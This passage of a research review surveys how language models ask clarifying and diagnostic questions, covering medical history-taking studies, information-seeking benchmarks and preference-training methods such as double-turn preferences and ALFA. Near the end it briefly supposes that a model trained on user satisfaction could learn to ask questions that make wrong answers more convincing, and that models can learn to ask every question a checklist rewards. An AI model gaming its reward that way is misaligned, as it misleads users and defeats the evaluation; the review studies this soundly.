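| Opening the conversation | 3 | no significant difference (p = 0.13) |
| General history | 3.5 | 2.46, against 2.03 without feedback (p = 0.004) |
| Targeted history | 1.5 | no significant difference (p = 0.60) |
| Diagnosis and management | 1 | no significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| Closing the conversation | 1 | no significant difference (p = 0.31) |
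| Total | 10 | 7.39, against 6.68 without feedback (p < 0.001) |

About 60% of the total gain came from the general history. The share of students who passed rose from 80% to 97%, so the feedback worked well by the examination's own standard. Targeted history-taking hardly changed, even though the comments had also covered questions specific to rheumatology. The seminars may have already taught both groups what to ask, or this part, worth only 1.5 points, may have left little room for a difference to appear. Diagnostic accuracy showed no clear gain either, which is less surprising because the feedback did not cover it. Because the examination used a single patient, content specificity makes it hard to know how the students would have done with another disease.

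*A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 students to a language-model training system or to ordinary role-play. The main measure of skill was again a history-taking examination. The groups also practised in different ways, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the feedback.

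These studies gave feedback after whole interviews. The closest human equivalent to turn-level critique is in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, where mental health professionals received comments on each question and answer during the interview. Experts checked 1,108 of these exchanges and found the feedback completely correct for 79%, but the system's praise for asking an open question was wrong in 31% of cases. Of the 28 participants, 17 diagnosed both of their simulated patients correctly. Every participant received feedback, so the study can't show whether the comments helped. The comments also covered interviewing techniques such as empathy and open questions, which a person can master without learning which question would separate two diagnoses.

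### What a student can do with a comment

Feedback to students differs from most training feedback to models because a student can work out why a teacher made a comment. If a teacher writes "you didn't ask about the other foot", the student may realise that nerve damage tends to be symmetrical, and later ask a patient with a numb hand about the other hand. A low score on a model's question only makes that wording less likely in similar conversations. Written critiques with corrections, like those of Zeng and colleagues, give a model more to learn from, but the model may still not learn the reasons behind them.

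Students often miss the reason too, so the contrast should not be exaggerated. At the end of their study, Doherty and colleagues asked participants to judge other people's choices and explain why. Of the 68 students who had settled on the right strategy, only 26 could explain why it was right. A bare checklist gives students little help with this. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* points out that checklist items often don't show whether a poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

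A model may also train on many thousands of scored conversations, whereas Borg and colleagues' students received five pages of comments. If needless questions earn marks, a student may ask a few more of them, but a model can learn to ask every question that earns a mark. The flaws of the long checklist would therefore probably do more damage in training than in an examination.

The third percentage worked in Doherty and colleagues' experiment because it let students see what a better choice would have revealed. Simulation does make this easier for developers, who can ask a simulated patient a different question and see the answer, while teachers can rarely rerun a consultation.

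## Where language models fail when they have to ask

Asking well takes four abilities. In the cough consultation, the model has to notice that a two-month cough has too many possible causes to diagnose straight away, choose to ask about medicines, keep asking until it learns that the tablet is ramipril, and recognise that ramipril can cause a cough. A failure in any of these can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and a developer who sees only the diagnosis can't tell which ability was missing.

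### Right answers without good questions

A developer also can't tell from a right answer that the model asked well. MediQ is a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice question about the case. Huang and colleagues, who devised the guessing game with the four swimming animals, gave the model Qwen3-30B only the opening information from MediQ's cases and didn't let it ask anything. It still got most of them right:

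| Set of cases | Opening information only | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 69% | 91% |
| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% |

On the test set, perfect questioning could raise this model's score by only about 28 percentage points. A score of 65% after a long consultation, which might look respectable, would mean its questions had gained it just a quarter of those points.

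Multiple-choice options make guessing easier. When *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) removed the options from medical exam cases but kept the rest of the information, models' accuracy fell by 10 to 26 points.

Huang and colleagues built their own benchmark, MT-InfoSeek (August 2026), to measure asking separately from answering. It contains 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and Twenty Questions. In all of these except Twenty Questions, the model chooses what to ask from a fixed list of unknown facts. A set of facts is sufficient if learning them always settles the answer, whatever they turn out to be. The number k is the size of the smallest sufficient set. One of Huang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, for example, reduces to

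F3 = 3C − F1 − 25

where the model has to find F3. It needs both C and F1, so k = 2.

The main measure is final sufficiency, which is whether the facts the model has collected by the end leave only one possible answer. Suppose C is 20 and F1 is 15, which makes F3 equal to 20. If one model asks for both numbers but miscalculates F3, and another asks only for C and happens to guess 20, the second scores higher on accuracy even though only the first has sufficient information.

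To make guessing less useful, Huang and colleagues also run the same problem with different hidden answers, which gives 9,006 versions in total. A model that always guessed "dolphin" in the animal game would be right only one time in four.

### Noticing that something is missing

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for missing information when, as in ordinary use, nobody tells them that a request is incomplete. To build their benchmark, VagueBench, they collected 4,930 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant, listed the goals and details in each one, and rewrote it in two vaguer versions. One original request asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points, with a focus on the economic implications. The first vague version says to "work on" the article rather than summarise it, but keeps the bullet points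 and the focus. The second drops those details too.

The next table shows how often seven models responded to the vague versions of 250 test requests with a question instead of an answer.

| Model | Goal removed | Goal and details removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
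| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Several of these models now have newer versions, which may behave differently. But within this group, the larger models didn't consistently ask questions more often than the smaller ones.

VagueBench counts every failure to ask about a vague request as an error, which is a little harsh, because a model can reasonably guess that someone who wants five bullet points about an article probably wants a summary. Zhang and colleagues also scored how well the final answers covered what the user wanted and avoided unsupported assumptions. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 when the goal was missing and 0.38 when details were missing too. Guessing was therefore most harmful on the vaguest requests, where this model asked only 2% of the time.

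Models may well notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. When Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts were missing from a logic problem, they answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete problems. Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rates of asking to 38% and 47%, and concluded that the ability is suppressed, not absent. However, with the same prompt, the model also asked questions on 43% of the complete requests, so it had become more willing to ask but hardly any better at telling when a question was needed. Their training method, DialogGRPO, did teach this distinction, and the trained model asked questions on roughly 90% of vague requests and 5% of complete ones.

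Models also underestimate how much is missing. In the logic problems, they could answer with any number from 0 to 4 or say they weren't sure. Fewer than half of their answers were correct when k was 2 or more. When k was 2, two of the possible answers were too low and two were too high, but models chose the low ones more than four times as often as the high ones.

### Choosing what to ask

Language models often fail to identify which facts they need to solve a problem. Huang and colleagues let models name up to four facts they would want to know in a logic problem. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. Models solved these problems when they received the missing facts, so the logic itself was not the obstacle.

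In medical consultations, models ask sensible questions but leave out a lot. Mohamed and colleagues turned 1,387 exam cases into consultations with a simulated patient and measured how much of the patient's record each model uncovered. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, did much the same with almost 3,000 simulated patients. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, based their 437 patients on real hospital records, and an AI evaluator deducted points for specific failures. All three projects scored the questions separately from the information they brought in:

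| Test | Quality of the questions | Information gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues, 15 models | 90–99% relevant | 10–37% of the record |
| Gong and colleagues, 11 models | relevance of 0.71–0.95 out of 1 | 19–39% of the relevant facts |
| Niu and colleagues, 12 models | 4.4–5.0 out of 5 | 2.1–3.0 out of 5 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It scored highest for questioning skill in Niu and colleagues' test (4.99) and repeated itself in only 1% of consultations, but it failed to cover the patient's past medical history in 93% of them. A critic who graded its questions one by one would have found almost nothing to correct, because the problem was the missing questions about medical history.

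Low coverage isn't always a fault, since experienced doctors also skip questions that wouldn't change the diagnosis. In Mohamed and colleagues' test, Kimi-K2.5 uncovered only 14% of the record but had the highest accuracy, diagnosing 42% of cases correctly. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, uncovered 37% of the record and diagnosed 36% of cases correctly.

Gong and colleagues provide better evidence that the missing information mattered. Each model asked its own questions, but GPT-5 always made the diagnosis, so differences in accuracy came from the questioning. GPT-5 was right in 40% of cases when it saw only the patient's main complaint and in 85% when it saw the full profile. It was right in 69% when GPT-4o, the best questioner, asked the questions. GPT-4o's questions therefore produced only about 64% of the improvement that the full profile did.

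One reason models choose poor questions is that they drop alternative diagnoses too soon, and then have little reason to ask the questions that would bring them back. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, had five models interview 345 simulated psychiatric patients, who revealed a symptom only when asked about it. Before each question, the model listed the disorders it was considering, and the researchers compared this list with the disorders that the evidence still allowed. Of the disorders Claude Sonnet 5 listed, 72% were still possible, but it listed only 59% of all the disorders that were still possible. Most of the other models had the same tendency, although GPT-5.4 kept a broader list.

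Language models show a related weakness in Twenty Questions. Huang and colleagues found that models' early questions quickly narrowed down the type of object, but their later questions often failed to separate the last few similar candidates. In medicine, similar diagnoses may need different treatments.

### Early mistakes and later questions

MT-InfoSeek also provides evidence on how much a single question matters. Huang and colleagues counted a question as correct if it asked for a fact in the smallest sufficient set. They then correlated models' average behaviour in the logic problems with how often they reached final sufficiency.

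When one fact was missing, models that asked more correct questions in their first three turns tended to succeed more often (r = 0.60), but this correlation disappeared when three were missing (r = −0.05). The correlation between success and the number of turns rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing, and it reached 0.97 for one type of gene-regulation problem with four missing facts.

Early questions still matter, since a model that asks for all three missing facts in its first three turns has what it needs. But the correlations, which compare models with each other, suggest that the models that do better on harder problems are the ones that keep asking. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that can ask for one fact per turn and stops after two will usually fall short when three are missing.

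Models can often recover from a bad first question. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was correct with those in which the first was wrong but the second was correct. For 12 of 14 models, the two groups' rates of final sufficiency were within 5 percentage points of each other. This comparison leaves out conversations in which both questions were wrong. The models could also usually take up to ten turns, and asking questions carried no penalty. The result shows that one wasted turn does little harm when there are turns to spare, which may not be true when a patient has little tolerance for questions or a test is expensive.

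If a model had mentioned the needed facts in its written reasoning about its first question, it was more likely to recover by asking for one of them next. Merely noting that more information was needed made almost no difference.

Replies also help a model choose its next question. Models often collected more of the necessary facts when they spread the same number of questions over several turns than when they asked many at once. In the medical problems, where asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy, the best predictor of a model's accuracy was how many of the necessary facts it obtained, and the second best was generally whether it asked for them in the right order. The models still made some errors when they could read the clinical guidelines during the consultation.

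These results suggest that anyone grading questions one at a time should pay as much attention to the later turns as to the opening. Correct questions from the fourth turn onwards still correlated with success (r = 0.46 to 0.48), so grades for individual questions can be informative. But each grade has to depend on what the model already knows. The critic also has to grade the decision to answer, because otherwise it would miss the mistake when a model asks two good questions and then guesses when it needed a third.

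### Knowing when to stop

It's tempting to treat a short consultation as a sign of stopping too soon. Mohamed and colleagues report that models ended between 45% and nearly 100% of their consultations before the limit of 20 turns. But doctors stop early too. In the same study, three resident physicians and five models interviewed the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases:

| Who asked the questions | Correct diagnoses | Average number of turns |
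|---|---|---|
| Three resident physicians | 48% | 7.3 |
| Five models | 27% | 12.3 |
| HuatuoGPT, the quickest of the five | 25% | 5.3 |

The physicians were right almost twice as often as the models and needed about 40% fewer turns. They asked more targeted questions, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless when lying down, while the models tended to ask general screening questions. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three physicians. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were fairly old, so the gap may be smaller today.

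Letting models talk for longer doesn't solve the problem. When Mohamed and colleagues raised the limit on turns, the models asked more relevant questions, but their accuracy levelled off after about 6 to 12 turns.

Some models, however, stop asking too soon. In Gong and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 asked about five questions per patient, and GPT-5 diagnosed 56% of those patients correctly. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, asked about ten and helped GPT-5 reach 65%. In some of MT-InfoSeek's arithmetic problems, models that could ask for only one number per turn often stopped early and guessed.

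The best stopping point also seems to depend on the model. The three strongest models in Shin and colleagues' psychiatric interviews had similar accuracy, but one of them took about twice as many turns as the others:

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Average number of turns | Share of the required evidence collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 8.4 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 15.1 | 73% |
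| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 7.3 | 67% |

The evidence in the last column is what the diagnostic criteria require for the model's final diagnosis. GPT-5.4 gathered slightly more of this evidence by asking extra questions, but its diagnoses were no more accurate.

### Using the reply

A model can ask the right question, get a useful reply and still answer wrongly. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tested this with questions about company accounts. If a user asks for the net sales of a product and the table covers two years, the model should ask which year they mean. Before training, two small models almost never asked. Su and Healey then trained them on example conversations:

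| Model after training | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Right answer after asking | Right answer to a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 18% | 36% |

The models learned when to ask much faster than they learned to answer. Su and Healey conclude that the main bottleneck comes after the clarification, but their results only partly support this. A model that asked the wrong clarifying question got no useful reply, yet its wrong answer still counts in the third column. Both models also got most of the clear questions wrong, so a large part of their difficulty was reading financial tables rather than using a reply.

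Huang and colleagues isolated the effect more cleanly by having different models name the hidden object from the same questions and replies, taken from finished games of Twenty Questions. Stronger models named it more reliably, so some of the failures were not caused by the questions. Gong and colleagues did the reverse, varying the questions while using GPT-5 for every diagnosis.

Models also often fail to commit to a diagnosis. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached a wrong result. In 40% of them, the model hedged between diagnoses or suggested general further tests even though it had enough evidence to decide. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that the human reviewers considered decisive. Penalising the model's questions in the first group would be a mistake, because the error there was the failure to decide.

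Models rarely ask the follow-up question that a vague reply needs. In Niu and colleagues' test, each of the twelve models failed to follow up on uncertain answers in roughly 90% or more of cases. If the patient with the cough wasn't sure whether he took any regular medicines, such a model would probably move on to the next topic instead of asking whether he has high blood pressure or what is in his bathroom cabinet. This weakness doesn't show up when simulated patients always give clear answers. When Gong and colleagues made their patients less forthcoming, vaguer and more emotional, GPT-4o-Mini's accuracy fell from 58% to 51%.

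Finally, a model can collect evidence for the wrong conclusion. In 30% of Llama 3.3 70B's psychiatric interviews and 19% of Qwen3 235B's, the model gathered evidence that supported its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong. The students in Doherty and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake when they uncovered both percentages for one island and never looked at the other island's. A critic who checked only whether each question fitted the model's working diagnosis would approve of these interviews.

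## Why judging one reply at a time can discourage questions

Models often recognise that a request is unclear and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), most models correctly labelled ambiguous questions, often 60–80% of the time, although they were worse at recognising clear ones. When they had to answer the ambiguous questions, they rarely asked what the user meant.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested that this behaviour comes from the way developers collect preferences. Their argument has four steps:

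- Judges compare single replies to the same message.
- A clarifying question doesn't yet give the user what they wanted, while a guessed answer looks complete.
- Judges therefore tend to prefer the guess, even when asking would have led to a better answer.
- Preference training makes the model's replies more like the ones judges preferred, so the model learns to guess.

Zhang, Knox and Choi offered this as speculation, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

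### Questions and guesses side by side

Comparing single replies is standard practice. For example, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several responses to the same prompt. A judge may therefore have to compare a guess that already answers the request with a question that is at best a step towards an answer.

It is harder to show that judges undervalue clarifying questions. One indirect sign is that some reward models favour long replies. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a reward model trained on people's comparisons of replies chose a correct reply over an incorrect one 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was long. Clarifying questions are usually much shorter than answers, so this bias would probably count against them. A similar model trained on multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias is avoidable.

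Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They searched UltraFeedback, a large dataset of preferences judged by a language model, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The search counted every question, even a closing offer of more help. The judge was therefore more likely to reject replies with questions, but it may have done so for other reasons.

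### When guessing is the right choice

A judge is sometimes right to prefer a guess over a question. Suppose ten people ask an assistant about the weekend weather in Portland. Nine mean Portland, Oregon, and one means Portland, Maine. If the assistant guesses Oregon, nine people get their answer at once, and the tenth notices the mistake and writes one more message. If the assistant asks which Portland they mean, all ten have to write another message.

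Now suppose ten people ask for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Nine want it for an adult and one wants it for a small child. The odds are the same, but a wrong guess could seriously harm the child. If the likeliest reading is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c, asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c

With p = 0.9, asking is better only if a wrong guess does more than ten times as much harm as a question. A wrong guess about the weather is hardly that harmful, but a wrong guess about the dose clearly is.

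A careful judge could work this out without seeing another turn, by imagining what each person would do next, so questions don't inevitably lose when replies are judged one at a time. But judges may simply look for a complete answer and treat the weather and the dose alike. Majority voting can make this worse, because nine judges who picture an adult will outvote one who pictures a child.

Even correct judgements could discourage questions. If most requests have one likely meaning, most comparisons will rightly favour the direct answer. A model trained on these comparisons may learn a general habit of answering directly, and then guess about the painkiller instead of asking.

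### What preference training changes

Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether training passes such a preference on to the model. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. At ten points during each stage, they gave the model real emotional-support conversations between two people and had it write its own version of each supporter message.

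They use "clarification" only for questions that check what the other person meant. A request for further information, such as the doctor's question about regular medicines, counts as a follow-up. The table shows how many messages contained each type of question. Agreement measures whether the model asked questions at the same points as the human supporter. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

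| | Human supporters | Before DPO | After DPO | Agreement before DPO | Agreement after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Clarifications | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Agreement fell steadily during DPO (correlation with training time was −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.78 for clarifications). Training on example conversations had no such effect. Clarifications became slightly more common after DPO, but the rates before and after are too low to tell apart reliably.

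Llama models trained on real human preferences showed a similar pattern. Agreement fell by about 40%, while the rate of questions and acknowledgements fell by 7% or 12%, depending on the training algorithm. Preference training seems to have affected the timing of questions more than their frequency.

It also can't explain the whole shortage of questions. Before DPO began, the Mistral model asked for clarification only about a sixth as often as people did. The example conversations may be partly responsible, since only 12% of the assistant's replies in them contained a question.

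### How models compare with people

In the same study, GPT-3.5 wrote messages in place of tutors and persuaders as well as emotional supporters. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a request for clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Tutors asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the model, which never asked for it as a persuader or emotional supporter. But the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the tutors did (11.6% against 12.0%).

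The test used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and put it into conversations that people had written. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their messages, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also wrote about 16 times as many follow-up requests as the models did.

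These ratios compare people seeking help with models giving it, so part of the difference may come from their roles. In another set of conversations, a person played the assistant and also clarified in only 2% of messages. The tasks were different, but the result makes it hard to argue that models clarify only a third as often as a human assistant would.

Users' corrections and rephrased requests are better evidence that the models misunderstood people. Together they made up about 23% of users' messages to the models, compared with 7% of their messages to the human assistant. The human assistant asked questions just as rarely but had to be corrected much less, so a low rate of questions is not a fault in itself.

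### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to postpone the judgement by one exchange, which produces what they call double-turn preferences. An annotator answers the clarifying question according to what they meant, reads the model's next reply, and then decides whether it gives the answer they wanted. Several annotators with different meanings in mind do this for the same request. The question or direct answer that satisfies the most annotators is preferred, and a direct answer is preferred in any tie.

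Their experiments, published in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, simulated the annotators. They started from Google search questions that different people had answered differently. Each answer stood for one user, and a language model wrote that user's reply to the clarifying question.

Three small models first learned to ask questions from examples written by GPT-4. Each model then produced six candidate questions per request, and DPO trained it on pairs of better and worse candidates. In one version, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences ranked the candidates. In another, the ranking depended on how many simulated users got the answer they expected.

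The final test used 1,960 search questions, 1,172 of which had several possible answers. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the expected answers and adds fewer wrong ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, never asks | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, trained only on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
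| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Single-turn preferences helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models.

Judging one reply at a time can lead a model to ask too few questions, and it can also reward questions that merely look good. The comparison in the table measures only the second problem, because the candidates were all questions, with no guesses among them.

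The extra turn may not account for the whole gain, because the double-turn ranking also used the expected answers, which the reward model never saw. The simulated users, unlike real ones, also knew the answer they were looking for. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints may have remained. Such hints could be one reason Llama 2's score rose from 31.0 to 38.3 even on questions with a single answer.

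A separate experiment did compare questions with direct answers. Double-turn preferences raised the share of requests on which the model asked a question from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3, and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. F1 rose by 1 to 4 points.

The models became only slightly better at deciding when to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi checked whether Llama 2 answered directly when the request was clear and its direct answer was right. It made the correct decision 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a random choice with the same share of direct answers. Its decisions matched people's labels of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. A separate classifier matched the labels better (59.0%) but led to slightly worse answers. The Llama 2 that chose when to ask scored 24.3 on F1, compared with 32.8 for the version that always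 asked.

Double-turn preferences treat the two requests with nine-to-one odds alike. A guess satisfies nine of the ten people, but a question satisfies all ten if the model uses their replies correctly, so the question is preferred. That is the right result for the painkiller request. It is the wrong result for the weather request, because the extra turn counts against a question only when it ties with a guess.

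The result also depends on what the model does with the reply. If it answers one person wrongly after asking, the question satisfies only nine people and loses instead of tying. Su and Healey's models often answered wrongly after asking. With models like these, double-turn preferences could lead to a good question being rejected because of a later mistake.

### From one question to several

Later methods addressed some of these limits. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to adjust its behaviour to stated penalties, so a developer can set a high penalty on questions for weather requests and a low one for medical requests. After training, the model answered directly more often overall, but asked more questions when a request was ambiguous. CollabLLM, another training method, simulates how a conversation might continue beyond the next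 reply.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to requests for images in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed details from a full description, let the model ask a simulated user several questions, and rewarded it for the share of the missing details that its final description recovered. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference image more closely than the original model did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 experiments provided because real people wrote the requests and decided when to stop answering.

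### Telling judges to value questions

If judges undervalue questions, developers could instruct them not to. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the Arena-Hard benchmark, instructs judges to treat asking for clarification as more helpful than answering on assumptions when a request has more than one interpretation. Developers can use similar rules in training. *When and What to Ask* (2026), for instance, uses rubric-based rewards to train models to ask for clarification.

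This is a good counterargument to the claim that a judge of single replies must prefer guesses. But Arena-Hard's rule covers any ambiguity, so a judge who followed it literally would want the assistant to ask about Portland. The rule also doesn't help the judge choose between two questions.

Single verdicts can also be unreliable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the Arena-Hard judge repeatedly on the same pairs of replies. The outcome changed for 21% of the pairs, although the overall score moved by only about one point. When the judge had scored the replies as equal, a rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% for the clearest verdicts. If the choice between a sensible guess and a useful question is often close, many individual labels will be arbitrary. Yorke didn't test the clarification rule separately. The changes went in both directions about equally,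 so such errors would make training noisier without necessarily pushing the model towards guessing.

### Users who want an answer

Users often want direct answers, and questions take up their time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) deducts points for long conversations, among other things. One model, K2-Think V2, succeeded relatively often but had a strongly negative score because it took too many turns and incurred heavy penalties.

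This is a serious objection to training models to ask whenever a request is ambiguous, but it is much weaker when a wrong guess is dangerous or hard to notice. The person asking about the weather can see that the forecast is for Oregon, but a parent may not realise that a dose is meant for adults.

### Telling models to ask

A prompt can raise the rate of questions without further training, as it did on VagueBench, but a model that asks more often doesn't necessarily ask when it should. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an untrained model asked a question in 52% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous cases. It was slightly less accurate than a model that never asked.

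Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 with and without an instruction to ask about ambiguity. A simulated user corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. On ambiguous search questions, the average conversation went as follows, with later irrelevant questions counting more heavily than early ones:

| Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
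|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Told to clarify | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |

With the simple instruction, GPT-5.4 made far fewer wrong assumptions, but it asked many needless questions and conversations more than doubled in length. The instruction worked better on requests for charts, where it raised the share of trouble-free conversations from 20% to 30%.

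The refined prompt did best on all three of Dutta and colleagues' benchmarks. They wrote it by using a coding assistant to review 600 complete conversations for recurring mistakes. Prompting can therefore help a model choose when to ask, but this prompt came from feedback on later turns.

Shaikh and colleagues also had some success in 2025 with a prompt they used selectively. They trained a model to predict from a user's first message whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. When it predicted this, they added an instruction to ask a question. Llama 3.1 8B then responded appropriately to 54% of test requests, while models without this help averaged about 23%. But they had chosen the test requests using similar prediction models, which probably made the method look better than it would in ordinary use.

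### Questions that merely look good

Even experts find it hard to choose the best question when they can't see the reply. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), pairs of experienced Unix administrators read a technical support post and chose the best of ten possible questions. In 72% of cases, at least one of the two picked the question that someone had actually asked, but both picked it in only 20%. These results suggest that a single expert's choice is a weak training label, though the experts didn't necessarily choose badly, since several questions may have been equally useful.

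Seeing the final answer helps only if the judge checks it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, with stated requirements. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before making its recommendations. Some recommendations broke one of the requirements.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who hadn't. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations (55 seconds on average, versus 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% versus 39%). They were especially likely to accept a faulty recommendation on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%, versus 43% for other topics).

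Some of the extra satisfaction was justified, because the recommendations reflected the preferences people had just given. But the questions also made people less careful. A model trained on users' satisfaction at the end of a conversation could learn to ask questions that make a wrong answer more convincing. Double-turn preferences avoid this only when the annotators compare the final answer with what they originally needed.

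## Judging a question by its wording and purpose

A critic can judge a question as soon as the model has asked it, knowing only the conversation so far. This is the simplest form of turn-level critique and requires the least work, since nobody has to answer the question or continue the conversation. But the critic has little information, as did the Unix administrators who seldom agreed on the best question. Whether such judgements can still teach a model to ask good questions depends on what the critic looks for and what it already knows.

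### Six attributes of a clinical question

The main evidence that they can comes from a training method called ALFA. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning*, argue that people's judgements of whether a question is "good" are too noisy to train on directly. They divide the idea into six attributes that are easier to check:

| Attribute | What a good question does |
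|---|---|
| Clarity | avoids ambiguity and needless complexity |
| Focus | asks for one specific piece of missing information |
| Answerability | asks for something the patient can tell the doctor, without jargon |
| Medical accuracy | agrees with established medical knowledge |
| Diagnostic relevance | asks about symptoms, risk factors or context that narrow down the diagnosis |
| Avoiding diagnostic bias | doesn't steer the conversation towards one diagnosis |

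Preference training needs pairs of better and worse questions, but in a real conversation only one question follows each message. Li and colleagues therefore created pairs from 4,463 questions on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe health problems and others reply. For each attribute, they had a large language model (Llama 3.1 405B) write one better and one worse version of each question, aiming to change only that attribute. In the cough consultation, a less clear version of the question about medicines might be "Is there anything you use?", and a more biased one might be "Could a blood-pressure tablet be causing this?"

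The original question and its two rewrites give three pairs per attribute. GPT-4o then compared the questions in each pair, and Li and colleagues discarded the 13.9% of pairs that it ranked in the wrong order, leaving about 69,000 training pairs.

GPT-4o's instructions included the final diagnosis and the conclusion of the case, which were not in the conversation so far. But this extra information affected only which pairs passed the filter, and training on the unfiltered pairs lowered diagnostic accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

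Li and colleagues tried three ways of combining the six attributes: pooling all the pairs to train one model, training a reward model for each attribute and averaging them, and training a separate question-writer for each attribute and averaging those. Averaging here means taking the mean of the networks' weights, which produces a single network.

### The effect on diagnosis

The test used MediQ's simulated patient and 302 multiple-choice cases from the same forum. Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the questions. A fixed Llama model decided when to stop asking and chose the diagnosis, so the test isolates the effect of the questions. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses for a small and a medium-sized question-writer, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters:

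| How the question-writer was trained | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 73% |
| Imitating the forum's questions | 79% | 85% |
| Imitating the forum's questions and the improved versions | 84% | 86% |
| Pairs that differ in overall quality | 84% | 86% |
| Pairs for each of the six attributes | 88% | 88% |

Li and colleagues report that ALFA reduced diagnostic errors by 56.6%, the difference between the first and last rows for the 8B model. But most of that improvement came from imitating the forum's questions, without any critique. Compared with imitation alone, ALFA reduced errors by about 20% for the 8B model and 42% for the 3B model.

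Learning from pairs also worked better than imitating the improved questions, so the models seem to have learned something extra from the comparison with worse versions. For the 8B model, though, the gap is only about seven cases out of 302. The medical experts who checked the test disagreed with its answer key in roughly one case in nine, so small differences may not mean much.

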